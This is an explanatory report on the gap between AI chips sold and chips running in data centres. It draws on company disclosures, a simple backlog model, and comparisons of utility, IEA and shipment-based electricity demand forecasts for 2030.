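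The two datasets also overlap because researchers who don't know which chips a site contains infer the type from what its owner had bought a quarter earlier. The database's power figures are therefore a more independent check on sales data than its computing capacity figures.

### What single companies' figures confirm

OpenAI is the only leading AI developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over time in units of power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI reported about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, based on the mix of chips Nvidia was selling as OpenAI's capacity grew.

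OpenAI's spending gives a similar result. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI estimated the rate of spending at the end of the year and divided it by rental prices to get 1.64 million H100-equivalents, 6% below the estimate from power. The ranges are much wider than that difference, at 1.25 to 2.19 million from power and 1.14 to 2.41 million from spending. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, with 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

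OpenAI's spending helps settle what it meant by 1.9 GW. If the figure included cooling and other building loads, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100-equivalents, which is hard to reconcile with that spending. But OpenAI pays for computing it can use, so neither its spending nor its power figure shows how many chips its suppliers had in storage.

Power and spending figures are less consistent for Anthropic. In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, 74% of OpenAI's own capacity. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many Amazon and Google chips, which cost less. OpenAI's estimate of its competitor's capacity could also be wrong.

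CoreWeave is the clearest test of the conversion from chips to power because it has disclosed both. In 2024, it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Epoch AI's standard figures for an H100 server and other IT equipment give 1,454 watts per GPU, about 1% less.

Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would draw about 1.2 GW of IT power, but this is a weaker check because it uses Epoch AI's own estimate of 871 watts per chip. Amazon also said the chips had "landed", which Epoch AI notes could mean either delivered or running. But Amazon added that customers had reserved all of the capacity, which suggests that most of the chips were running.

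Epoch AI's site estimates put about 714,000 of these chips at New Carlisle, Indiana, and 320,000 in Mississippi at the end of 2025. Together, the two sites would hold 74% of the total Amazon reported, which is plausible. But when Epoch AI estimates the total from these two sites, it gets 1.9 million chips, over a third more than Amazon reported.

SpaceX's filings put the combined capacity of Colossus 1 and 2 at about 1.0 GW as of March 2026. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 Blackwells, and the two blocks at Colossus 2 had 110,000 Blackwells each. Based on Epoch AI's server figures, all these chips need about 0.83 GW of IT power, or 1.0 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. Without the second block, they need only 0.58 GW of IT power, so the 1.0 GW probably includes that block. However, SpaceX calls the figure "nameplate" capacity, so some of the chips may not have been running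 yet.

The SpaceX comparison can't reveal a stockpile either. Epoch AI estimates how many chips SpaceX owns mainly from what is running at these two sites, so the estimate would leave out most chips still in storage.

### What the law requires, and what would help most

Data-centre developers in the United States typically need building, water and air-quality permits, which many local governments put online. The permits describe planned buildings and equipment, not how many chips are running. Listed companies must also publish accounts, but these value inventories and equipment in dollars. When CoreWeave filed to sell shares in March 2025, it gave both its GPU count and its power capacity, but its quarterly results for 2025 gave only the power capacity.

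The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive, adopted in 2023, introduced yearly reporting for data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. Operators report their energy use and installed IT power, neither of which would include a chip stored in a warehouse. The EU publishes totals rather than figures for each site.

Metered load for each site would be the best evidence of how much electricity AI uses, but it would be less useful for finding idle chips, because a half-empty hall of busy chips can draw as much power as a full hall of lightly used ones. Reports of energised capacity would show how much power each site is allowed to use. But in Texas, large loads were using less than half of their approved capacity in mid-2026, so approved capacity is a poor guide to how many chips are running.

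Buyers' inventories would be the best evidence of the gap between chips sold and chips running. A useful report would give the number of chips a company owns but hasn't installed, when they arrived and what is delaying their installation. Counting idle chips directly would also avoid subtracting one large, uncertain number from another. Suppose vendors have sold 100 units of computing capacity and 80 are running. If each estimate can be wrong by 10%, the gap could be anywhere from 2 to 38 units. A direct count of the 20 idle units with the same 10% error would give 18 to 22.

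Analysts have to model even CoreWeave's inventory. Epoch AI estimates that the company owned about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025 and was running 497,000. The difference of 23,000 comes from assuming that CoreWeave takes delivery of chips about five weeks before it has power for them. If the wait was actually three months, CoreWeave had more chips in storage, and its published power figures wouldn't show it.

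## How does the gap change forecasts of power demand?

A forecast that counts every shipped chip as running predicts electricity demand too early. It may also overestimate demand, depending on what happens to the chips that are waiting. If chips wait only the usual three months or so, the error is modest, and in forecasts for 2030 it is much smaller than the uncertainty about how fast chip output will grow.

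### A simple model of the backlog

Suppose the capacity installed each quarter is the smaller of two amounts: the chips on hand and the newly powered space. Chips on hand include any left over from earlier quarters. So:

installed = the smaller of (chips left over + chips shipped) and (newly powered space)

chips still waiting = chips left over + chips shipped − installed

The numbers in this example are illustrative, with capacity in gigawatts of facility power. Shipments start at 4 GW a quarter and grow by 15% a quarter, or 1.75-fold a year. Powered space also starts at 4 GW a quarter but grows by only 8% a quarter, or 1.36-fold a year.

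| Quarter | Chips shipped | Newly powered space | Total chips waiting | Share of all chips shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 3% |
| 3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 7% |
| 4 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 5 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 13% |
| 6 | 8.0 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 16% |
| 7 | 9.3 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 19% |
| 8 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 12.4 | 23% |
| All | 54.9 | 42.5 | | |

After eight quarters, vendors have shipped 54.9 GW of chips, of which 42.5 GW are running and 12.4 GW are not yet running. De Vries-Gao's projection of 23 GW counts chips as running once TSMC has packaged them. The same method would give the full 54.9 GW here. If the idle chips ran at an average of 65% of their maximum power, they would use about 70 TWh a year, or about a seventh of the electricity that all the world's data centres used in 2025.

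The backlog is easy to miss at first because only 1.9 GW is waiting after a year. More than half of the final 12.4 GW builds up in the last two quarters. Running capacity still more than doubles during the second year, from 18.0 to 42.5 GW.

Waiting times wouldn't be very informative either. If owners install their oldest chips first, the last chips to start running in the eighth quarter shipped only about three and a half months earlier. That wait is close to the normal installation time, which the model leaves out.

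Adding an installation time changes how much of the backlog is due to power. Suppose every chip takes a full quarter to install, and space that opens early stays available. The 10.6 GW of chips shipped in the eighth quarter would then be waiting even with unlimited power. The power shortage adds nothing to the backlog before the eighth quarter, 1.7 GW in that quarter, and 5 GW in the next. A power shortage can therefore develop for almost two years before it leaves any extra chips idle, and the number of extra idle chips can then grow quickly.

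If the two growth rates were swapped, every shipped chip would run and 12.4 GW of powered space would be empty. A forecast of power demand based on shipments would be right, and one based on new grid connections would be too high. This case would be closer to the situation in 2026 if chips were the tighter limit.

### How the backlog could end

The 12.4 GW of waiting chips could have very different effects on electricity demand. The table continues the example for another four quarters under three assumptions.

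| Next four quarters | Chips shipped | New powered space | Old chips retired | Running at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power catches up | 42.6 GW | 54.9 GW | 0 | 97.5 GW |
| Buyers cut orders | 15.1 GW | 27.4 GW | 0 | 70.0 GW |
| New chips replace old ones | 42.6 GW | 27.4 GW | 27.5 GW | 70.0 GW |

Power supply would catch up and all the chips would be running after a year if developers opened 13.7 GW of space a quarter, twice as much as in the eighth quarter, while shipments stayed at 10.6 GW a quarter. The original demand forecast would then have been right except for the date. But utilities would have to serve 54.9 GW of new load in a year when vendors shipped only 42.6 GW of chips, so a forecast based on that year's sales would underestimate the growth in demand.

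If new space stayed at 6.9 GW a quarter, buyers might cut their orders instead. They could use up the backlog in a year by ordering 3.8 GW a quarter, 65% less than before. A forecaster who had expected shipments to continue at 10.6 GW a quarter would have predicted 97.5 GW of demand, and 27.5 GW of it would never appear because the chips would not be made. Utilities that had already built power stations for that demand could pass the cost to their other customers. Such a cut would show up in Nvidia's sales within a quarter or two, but in November 2026 the company raised its growth forecast.

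Owners could also keep buying chips and switch off older ones to make room. Vendors would then have shipped 97.5 GW of chips in total, but peak demand would be 70.0 GW, the same as if buyers had cut their orders. The data centres would do more computing than if orders had been cut.

But retirements free little power while sales are growing quickly. The 27.5 GW in this example is nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. To free that much power, owners would have to retire some chips that were only a year or two old, so replacement could plausibly clear only part of such a backlog.

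### How far ahead supply data can see

Sales figures show what companies will install over the next few months. In November 2026, Nvidia published its accounts for the quarter ending 25 October. If chips start running three months after they are sold, the last ones sold that quarter will start in late January 2027, about two months after the accounts were published.

Packaging and wafer capacity indicate chip supply perhaps one to two years ahead. TSMC announces expansions of its packaging lines well before they open, and new chip factories take years to build, so most of the factories that could supply chips in 2027 are already known. Shortages also limit how high a forecast can reasonably go. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027, which restricts how many AI chips manufacturers can make before then.

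Smith and colleagues estimate that product orders extend six months to two years ahead, and they consider shipment forecasts especially uncertain beyond that. They compared several releases of the forecasts they buy from IDC, a market research firm. The newer releases cut the number of GPUs and custom chips expected to ship in 2030 by as much as half. Yet IDC raised its revenue projections substantially between the middle and the end of 2025, because it now expected fewer but more expensive and more powerful chips.

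A count of chips is a poor basis for a long-range power forecast because the size of future chips is uncertain. IDC told the researchers that it forecasts high-end GPUs in units equivalent to Nvidia's B300, based on the amount of silicon in each one. A future chip with twice as much silicon as a B300 would count as two. Since power rises roughly in line with the amount of silicon, this method avoids some of the error from that uncertainty.

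Forecasts beyond about two years rest mainly on spending plans. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and expected to invest 75% more in 2026, or about $700 billion. If all of that went into sites that cost as much as Amazon's New Carlisle, about $32 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for 22 GW. This conversion is rough because the budgets also cover ordinary cloud servers and early work on sites that will open years later.

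Companies can also change their plans much faster than a utility can build a power station. The IEA warns that data-centre growth will depend on market sentiment, because the investments are now too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets.

Grid planners have to forecast further ahead than this data covers. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory, advanced packaging, gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines as bottlenecks, on a timeline of up to about six years. A utility deciding in 2026 whether to build a line for 2032 can't check its forecast against chip orders for that year, because buyers haven't placed them yet.

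### Why growth matters more than the delay

Epoch AI published two different growth rates for computing capacity in 2026. In January, it estimated that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. This estimate came from a trend fitted to quarterly chip sales (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*) and had a 90% interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). In October, Epoch AI reported growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months.

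The January rate includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The October rate is the better guide to the near future because it leaves out that surge, which is unlikely to repeat. Epoch AI also found some evidence that growth had slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown wasn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

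The difference becomes large within a few years. Over three years, growth of 3.3-fold a year multiplies computing capacity by about 36 (3.3³), while growth of 2.5-fold a year multiplies it by about 16 (2.5³).

Power grows more slowly, because each new generation of chips does more computing per watt:

growth in power = growth in computing ÷ growth in efficiency

OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing capacity grew around fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Computing capacity per watt therefore rose by about 33% a year. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, assumes efficiency gains of 33% to 52% a year, partly because chips are moving to less precise arithmetic, which uses less energy.

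| Yearly growth in computing | Computing after 3 years | Power after 3 years, efficiency up 33% a year | Power after 3 years, efficiency up 52% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 36-fold | 15-fold | 10-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 16-fold | 6.6-fold | 4.4-fold |

With efficiency improving by 33% a year, switching from one growth rate to the other changes the power forecast by a factor of 2.3. The deployment lag matters much less. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year, power demand grows 1.9-fold, and the fixed-lag formula implies that a three-month wait lowers running capacity by about 15%.

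Even the slowest growth in the table gives a very high forecast. A 4.4-fold increase over three years would take AI chips from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to about 133 GW at the end of 2028. At a 65% average draw, they would use 760 TWh a year, which is 80% of what the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030.

Growth in chip production will probably slow before then. Some of the recent growth came from moving TSMC's 3-nanometre lines to AI chips, and after 2027 there will probably be little capacity left to move. Further growth will need new factories or more efficient use of existing ones.

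### Forecasts from grid requests

Utilities usually start their demand forecasts from the projects that developers have told them about. Many of these projects will never open, and a single large one can change the forecast. The energy consultancy E3 (2025) reports that Georgia Power's expected large-load additions fell by 6 GW between the second and third quarters of 2025 as projects dropped out.

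US utilities expected 90 GW of new data-centre load by 2030, according to Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’*, while independent analysts expected about 65 GW. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) concludes that the utilities' figure is probably about 25 GW too high. It suggests that utilities give more weight to the chance that a project fails, shrinks or opens late, and to limits on equipment supply.

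The utilities also assumed that new load would run at a 96% load factor, meaning average demand would be 96% of peak. John Wilson of Grid Strategies called this unrealistic, since even AI data centres need downtime for maintenance.

Assuming both more new load and a higher load factor nearly doubles the forecast for electricity use. At a 96% load factor, 90 GW of new load would use 757 TWh a year. At 70%, a typical average for large AI sites, 65 GW would use 399 TWh. Smith and colleagues, who start from equipment shipments, expect American data centres to use 457 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, which is much closer to the lower figure.

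### Is there a ceiling set by chip output?

Developers can ask for any amount of power, but they can't install more chips than the world makes. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) uses this fact to test American load forecasts. The consultancy wrote the study for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group. The calculation has four steps:

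1. Add up the data-centre forecasts of grid operators and utilities that cover 77% of the American electricity sector, using the low end where they give a range. Load grows from just under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030, an increase of about 57 GW.
2. Estimate how much power each AI chip needs, including cooling and other equipment. The estimate is a little over 1,500 watts in 2025 and more than 1,750 watts in 2030.
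3. Divide the growth in load by the power per chip. American data centres would need an average of 5.8 million new chips a year.
4. Project world chip output from 3.85 million in 2023. At an average growth rate of 10.7% a year, it reaches 7.9 million in 2030.

On these assumptions, all the AI chips made worldwide from 2025 to 2030 would need 63 GW. The United States would have to install about 90% of them to use another 57 GW. London Economics International considered this unrealistic because the country accounted for less than half of world chip demand, and concluded that many of the planned data centres couldn't be built.

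The logic is sound, but the ceiling was far too low because London Economics International took its growth rates from the whole semiconductor industry, which also makes chips for cars, phones and washing machines. Output of AI chips was growing much faster. By de Vries-Gao's figures, Nvidia's output of leading AI chips rose 2.3-fold from 2023 to 2024, whereas the consultancy assumed an increase of 19% for all AI chips.

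| | London Economics International | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2024 | 4.6 million worldwide | Just over 7 million in the US (Smith and colleagues) |
| AI chips in 2030 | 7.9 million worldwide | 19 million in the US (Smith and colleagues) |
| Facility power per chip | 1.5 to 1.75 kW | 2.9 kW for a GB200 (Epoch AI's server figures) |
| US share | Under half of world chip demand | 72% of AI compute since 2022 (Epoch AI) |

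The chip counts aren't fully comparable, because Smith and colleagues include custom chips and assign all of them to the United States, as their data don't show how many went elsewhere. But that can't explain such a large difference. Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, including 300,000 or so sold by January of that year. The other 2.7 million or so would need about 8 GW at the GB200's power. The consultancy had allowed a little under 8 GW for all AI chips made worldwide in 2025.

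Changing only the power per chip would have weakened the conclusion considerably. At 2.9 kilowatts each, the consultancy's 39 million chips would need 113 GW, and the American forecasts would require half of those chips instead of 90%. With the 72% share from Epoch AI's analysis of customs records, the United States would have had more than enough chips to meet the forecasts, even at the consultancy's low rate of growth.

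Another check uses De Vries-Gao's estimate for hardware made in 2025, which would draw 13.6 GW on average, or about 21 GW at full power. Six years of production at that rate would yield hardware that draws 126 GW at full power, and the growth in the American forecasts would require 45% of it. The calculation also assumes that AI causes all the growth in load, although ordinary servers will cause some of it.

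The method still works for more extreme claims. At 21 GW a year, the world's chip factories would need about 20 years to make enough chips for the data centres in ERCOT's 474 GW of requests, even if every chip went to Texas. A chip ceiling is most useful over the next year or two, when the number of factories is nearly fixed, because manufacturers could build more by 2030.

### Shipment-based forecasts for 2030

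Smith and colleagues start from shipments and add no deployment lag. For each type of equipment, they calculate:

equipment in use this year = equipment in use last year + shipments − retirements

In the researchers' forecast, AI servers are retired five years after they ship. The researchers define equipment in use as servers that are switched on, so they count a server as running in the year it ships. They also leave out future changes in supply chains, regulation and the availability of grid power. Their forecast therefore shows how much electricity the expected equipment would use if owners could plug all of it in.

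In the main scenario, American data centres go from using 192 TWh in 2024 to 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity. The other scenarios change one or more assumptions.

| Scenario for 2030 | Electricity |
|---|---|
| Main scenario | 649 TWh |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh |
| 15% more custom chips | 664 TWh |
| AI chips last 4 years instead of 5 | 590 TWh |
| AI servers draw more power when idle and handle users' requests for more of the time | 782 TWh |
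| All the lowest assumptions together | 521 TWh |
| All the highest assumptions together | 843 TWh |

Electricity use in the main scenario grows by about 18% a year between 2028 and 2030, so a three-month deployment lag would lower the 2030 figure by 4%, to about 622 TWh. A full year's delay would lower it to 549 TWh. An ordinary installation time therefore affects the forecast less than any of the researchers' own changes except the one to custom chips, but a year's delay affects it more than losing 15% of AI chips.

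The largest change comes from how AI servers are used. In the main scenario, servers that answer users' requests are busy only 20% of the time in 2030, which implies that they draw about 36% of their maximum power on average. De Vries-Gao assumes 65% for AI hardware in general. Knowing exactly how many chips were running wouldn't settle which percentage is right.

The researchers also calculate from their forecast that data centres will need 148 GW of grid connections by 2030, an increase of 17.4 GW a year, if they use half of their connected capacity on average. If utilities connect less than that, and data centres neither use their connections more fully nor generate their own power, some of the equipment in the forecast will have to wait or go unsold.

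The IEA takes bottlenecks into account in its forecast. In April 2026, it projected that data centres worldwide would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of global electricity demand and roughly double the 485 TWh they used in 2025. Consumption at AI-focused sites would triple. The forecast had barely changed in a year, although investment and the number of planned projects had soared, because the IEA thought equipment shortages made faster growth before 2030 less likely. It saw more room for demand to exceed the forecast after 2030, once suppliers had expanded.

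The American and world forecasts are hard to reconcile, so either the American one is too high or the world one is too low. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres used about 234 TWh in 2025, which leaves 251 TWh of the IEA's total for the rest of the world. The same subtraction for 2030 leaves 301 TWh. If both forecasts were right, consumption outside the United States would grow by only 20% in five years, despite large projects in China, the Gulf and elsewhere.

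EPRI expected American AI data centres to grow from 5 GW in August 2025 to more than 50 GW by 2030. Its projections based on chip deliveries, on technology companies' spending and on data-centre plans gave broadly similar results. If the United States had half of the world's AI capacity, 50 GW there would mean about 100 GW worldwide. At the 72% share in Epoch AI's import data, the worldwide total would be about 70 GW.

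EPRI's starting point now looks too low. If 72% of the 30 GW of AI chips sold by the end of 2025 went to the United States, those chips needed about 22 GW of power. With a fifth of them not yet running, about 17 GW would have been in use, more than three times EPRI's figure from a few months earlier. If American AI capacity then grew 1.9-fold a year, it would pass 50 GW in the second half of 2027. Even with much slower growth, it could do so well before 2030.

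Even an accurate forecast of how many chips will be running can overstate demand on the grid, because some data centres generate their own power. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants could be supplying data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

### What earlier forecasts got wrong

In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark P. Mills wrote in *Forbes* that computing and the Internet could take half of America's electricity within a decade. Researchers at Berkeley Lab soon found that Huber and Mills had greatly overestimated how much power the existing equipment used. A quarter of a century later, American data centres used 4.7% of the country's electricity. That figure leaves out computers in homes and offices, but including them would still leave the total far below half.

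Huber and Mills multiplied a large number of devices by an overestimate of the power each one used, then assumed rapid growth. Forecasters who count AI chips can make the same mistake, although they have better data on how much power each machine uses. Koomey (2025), in *New report out today*, says future data-centre demand is uncertain, even though demand has begun to grow again.

Later forecasts have missed in both directions. Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2024 fell at the low end of the range it had published that December. One reason was that IDC had lowered its count of the GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024, so even the number of chips already sold was uncertain. Berkeley Lab had also assumed that AI servers answering users' requests were busy 40% of the time. Industry experts later said the figure was much lower, because companies need enough servers for the busiest hours. If a server is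 busy 20% of the time instead of 40%, its average draw falls from 52% of its maximum to 36%, which cuts its electricity use by almost a third.

Forecasts for 2030 have gone up since then. In early 2025, the IEA expected American data centres to use about 430 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues' newer forecast is 51% higher. They used broadly similar methods to the IEA's and attribute the difference to assumptions about server and chip shipments. In *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy*, Carter, King and colleagues (2026) modelled demand growing 30% faster through 2030 than the research firm Rhodium Group had assumed a year earlier.

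The IEA's forecasting has been most accurate over a short period. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reports that near-term server shipments were a key input to the IEA's 2025 forecast that the world's data centres would use 945 TWh in 2030. Their consumption grew by 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's projection. Many of the servers behind that growth were already on order when the IEA published the forecast, so 2025 was easier to predict than 2030.
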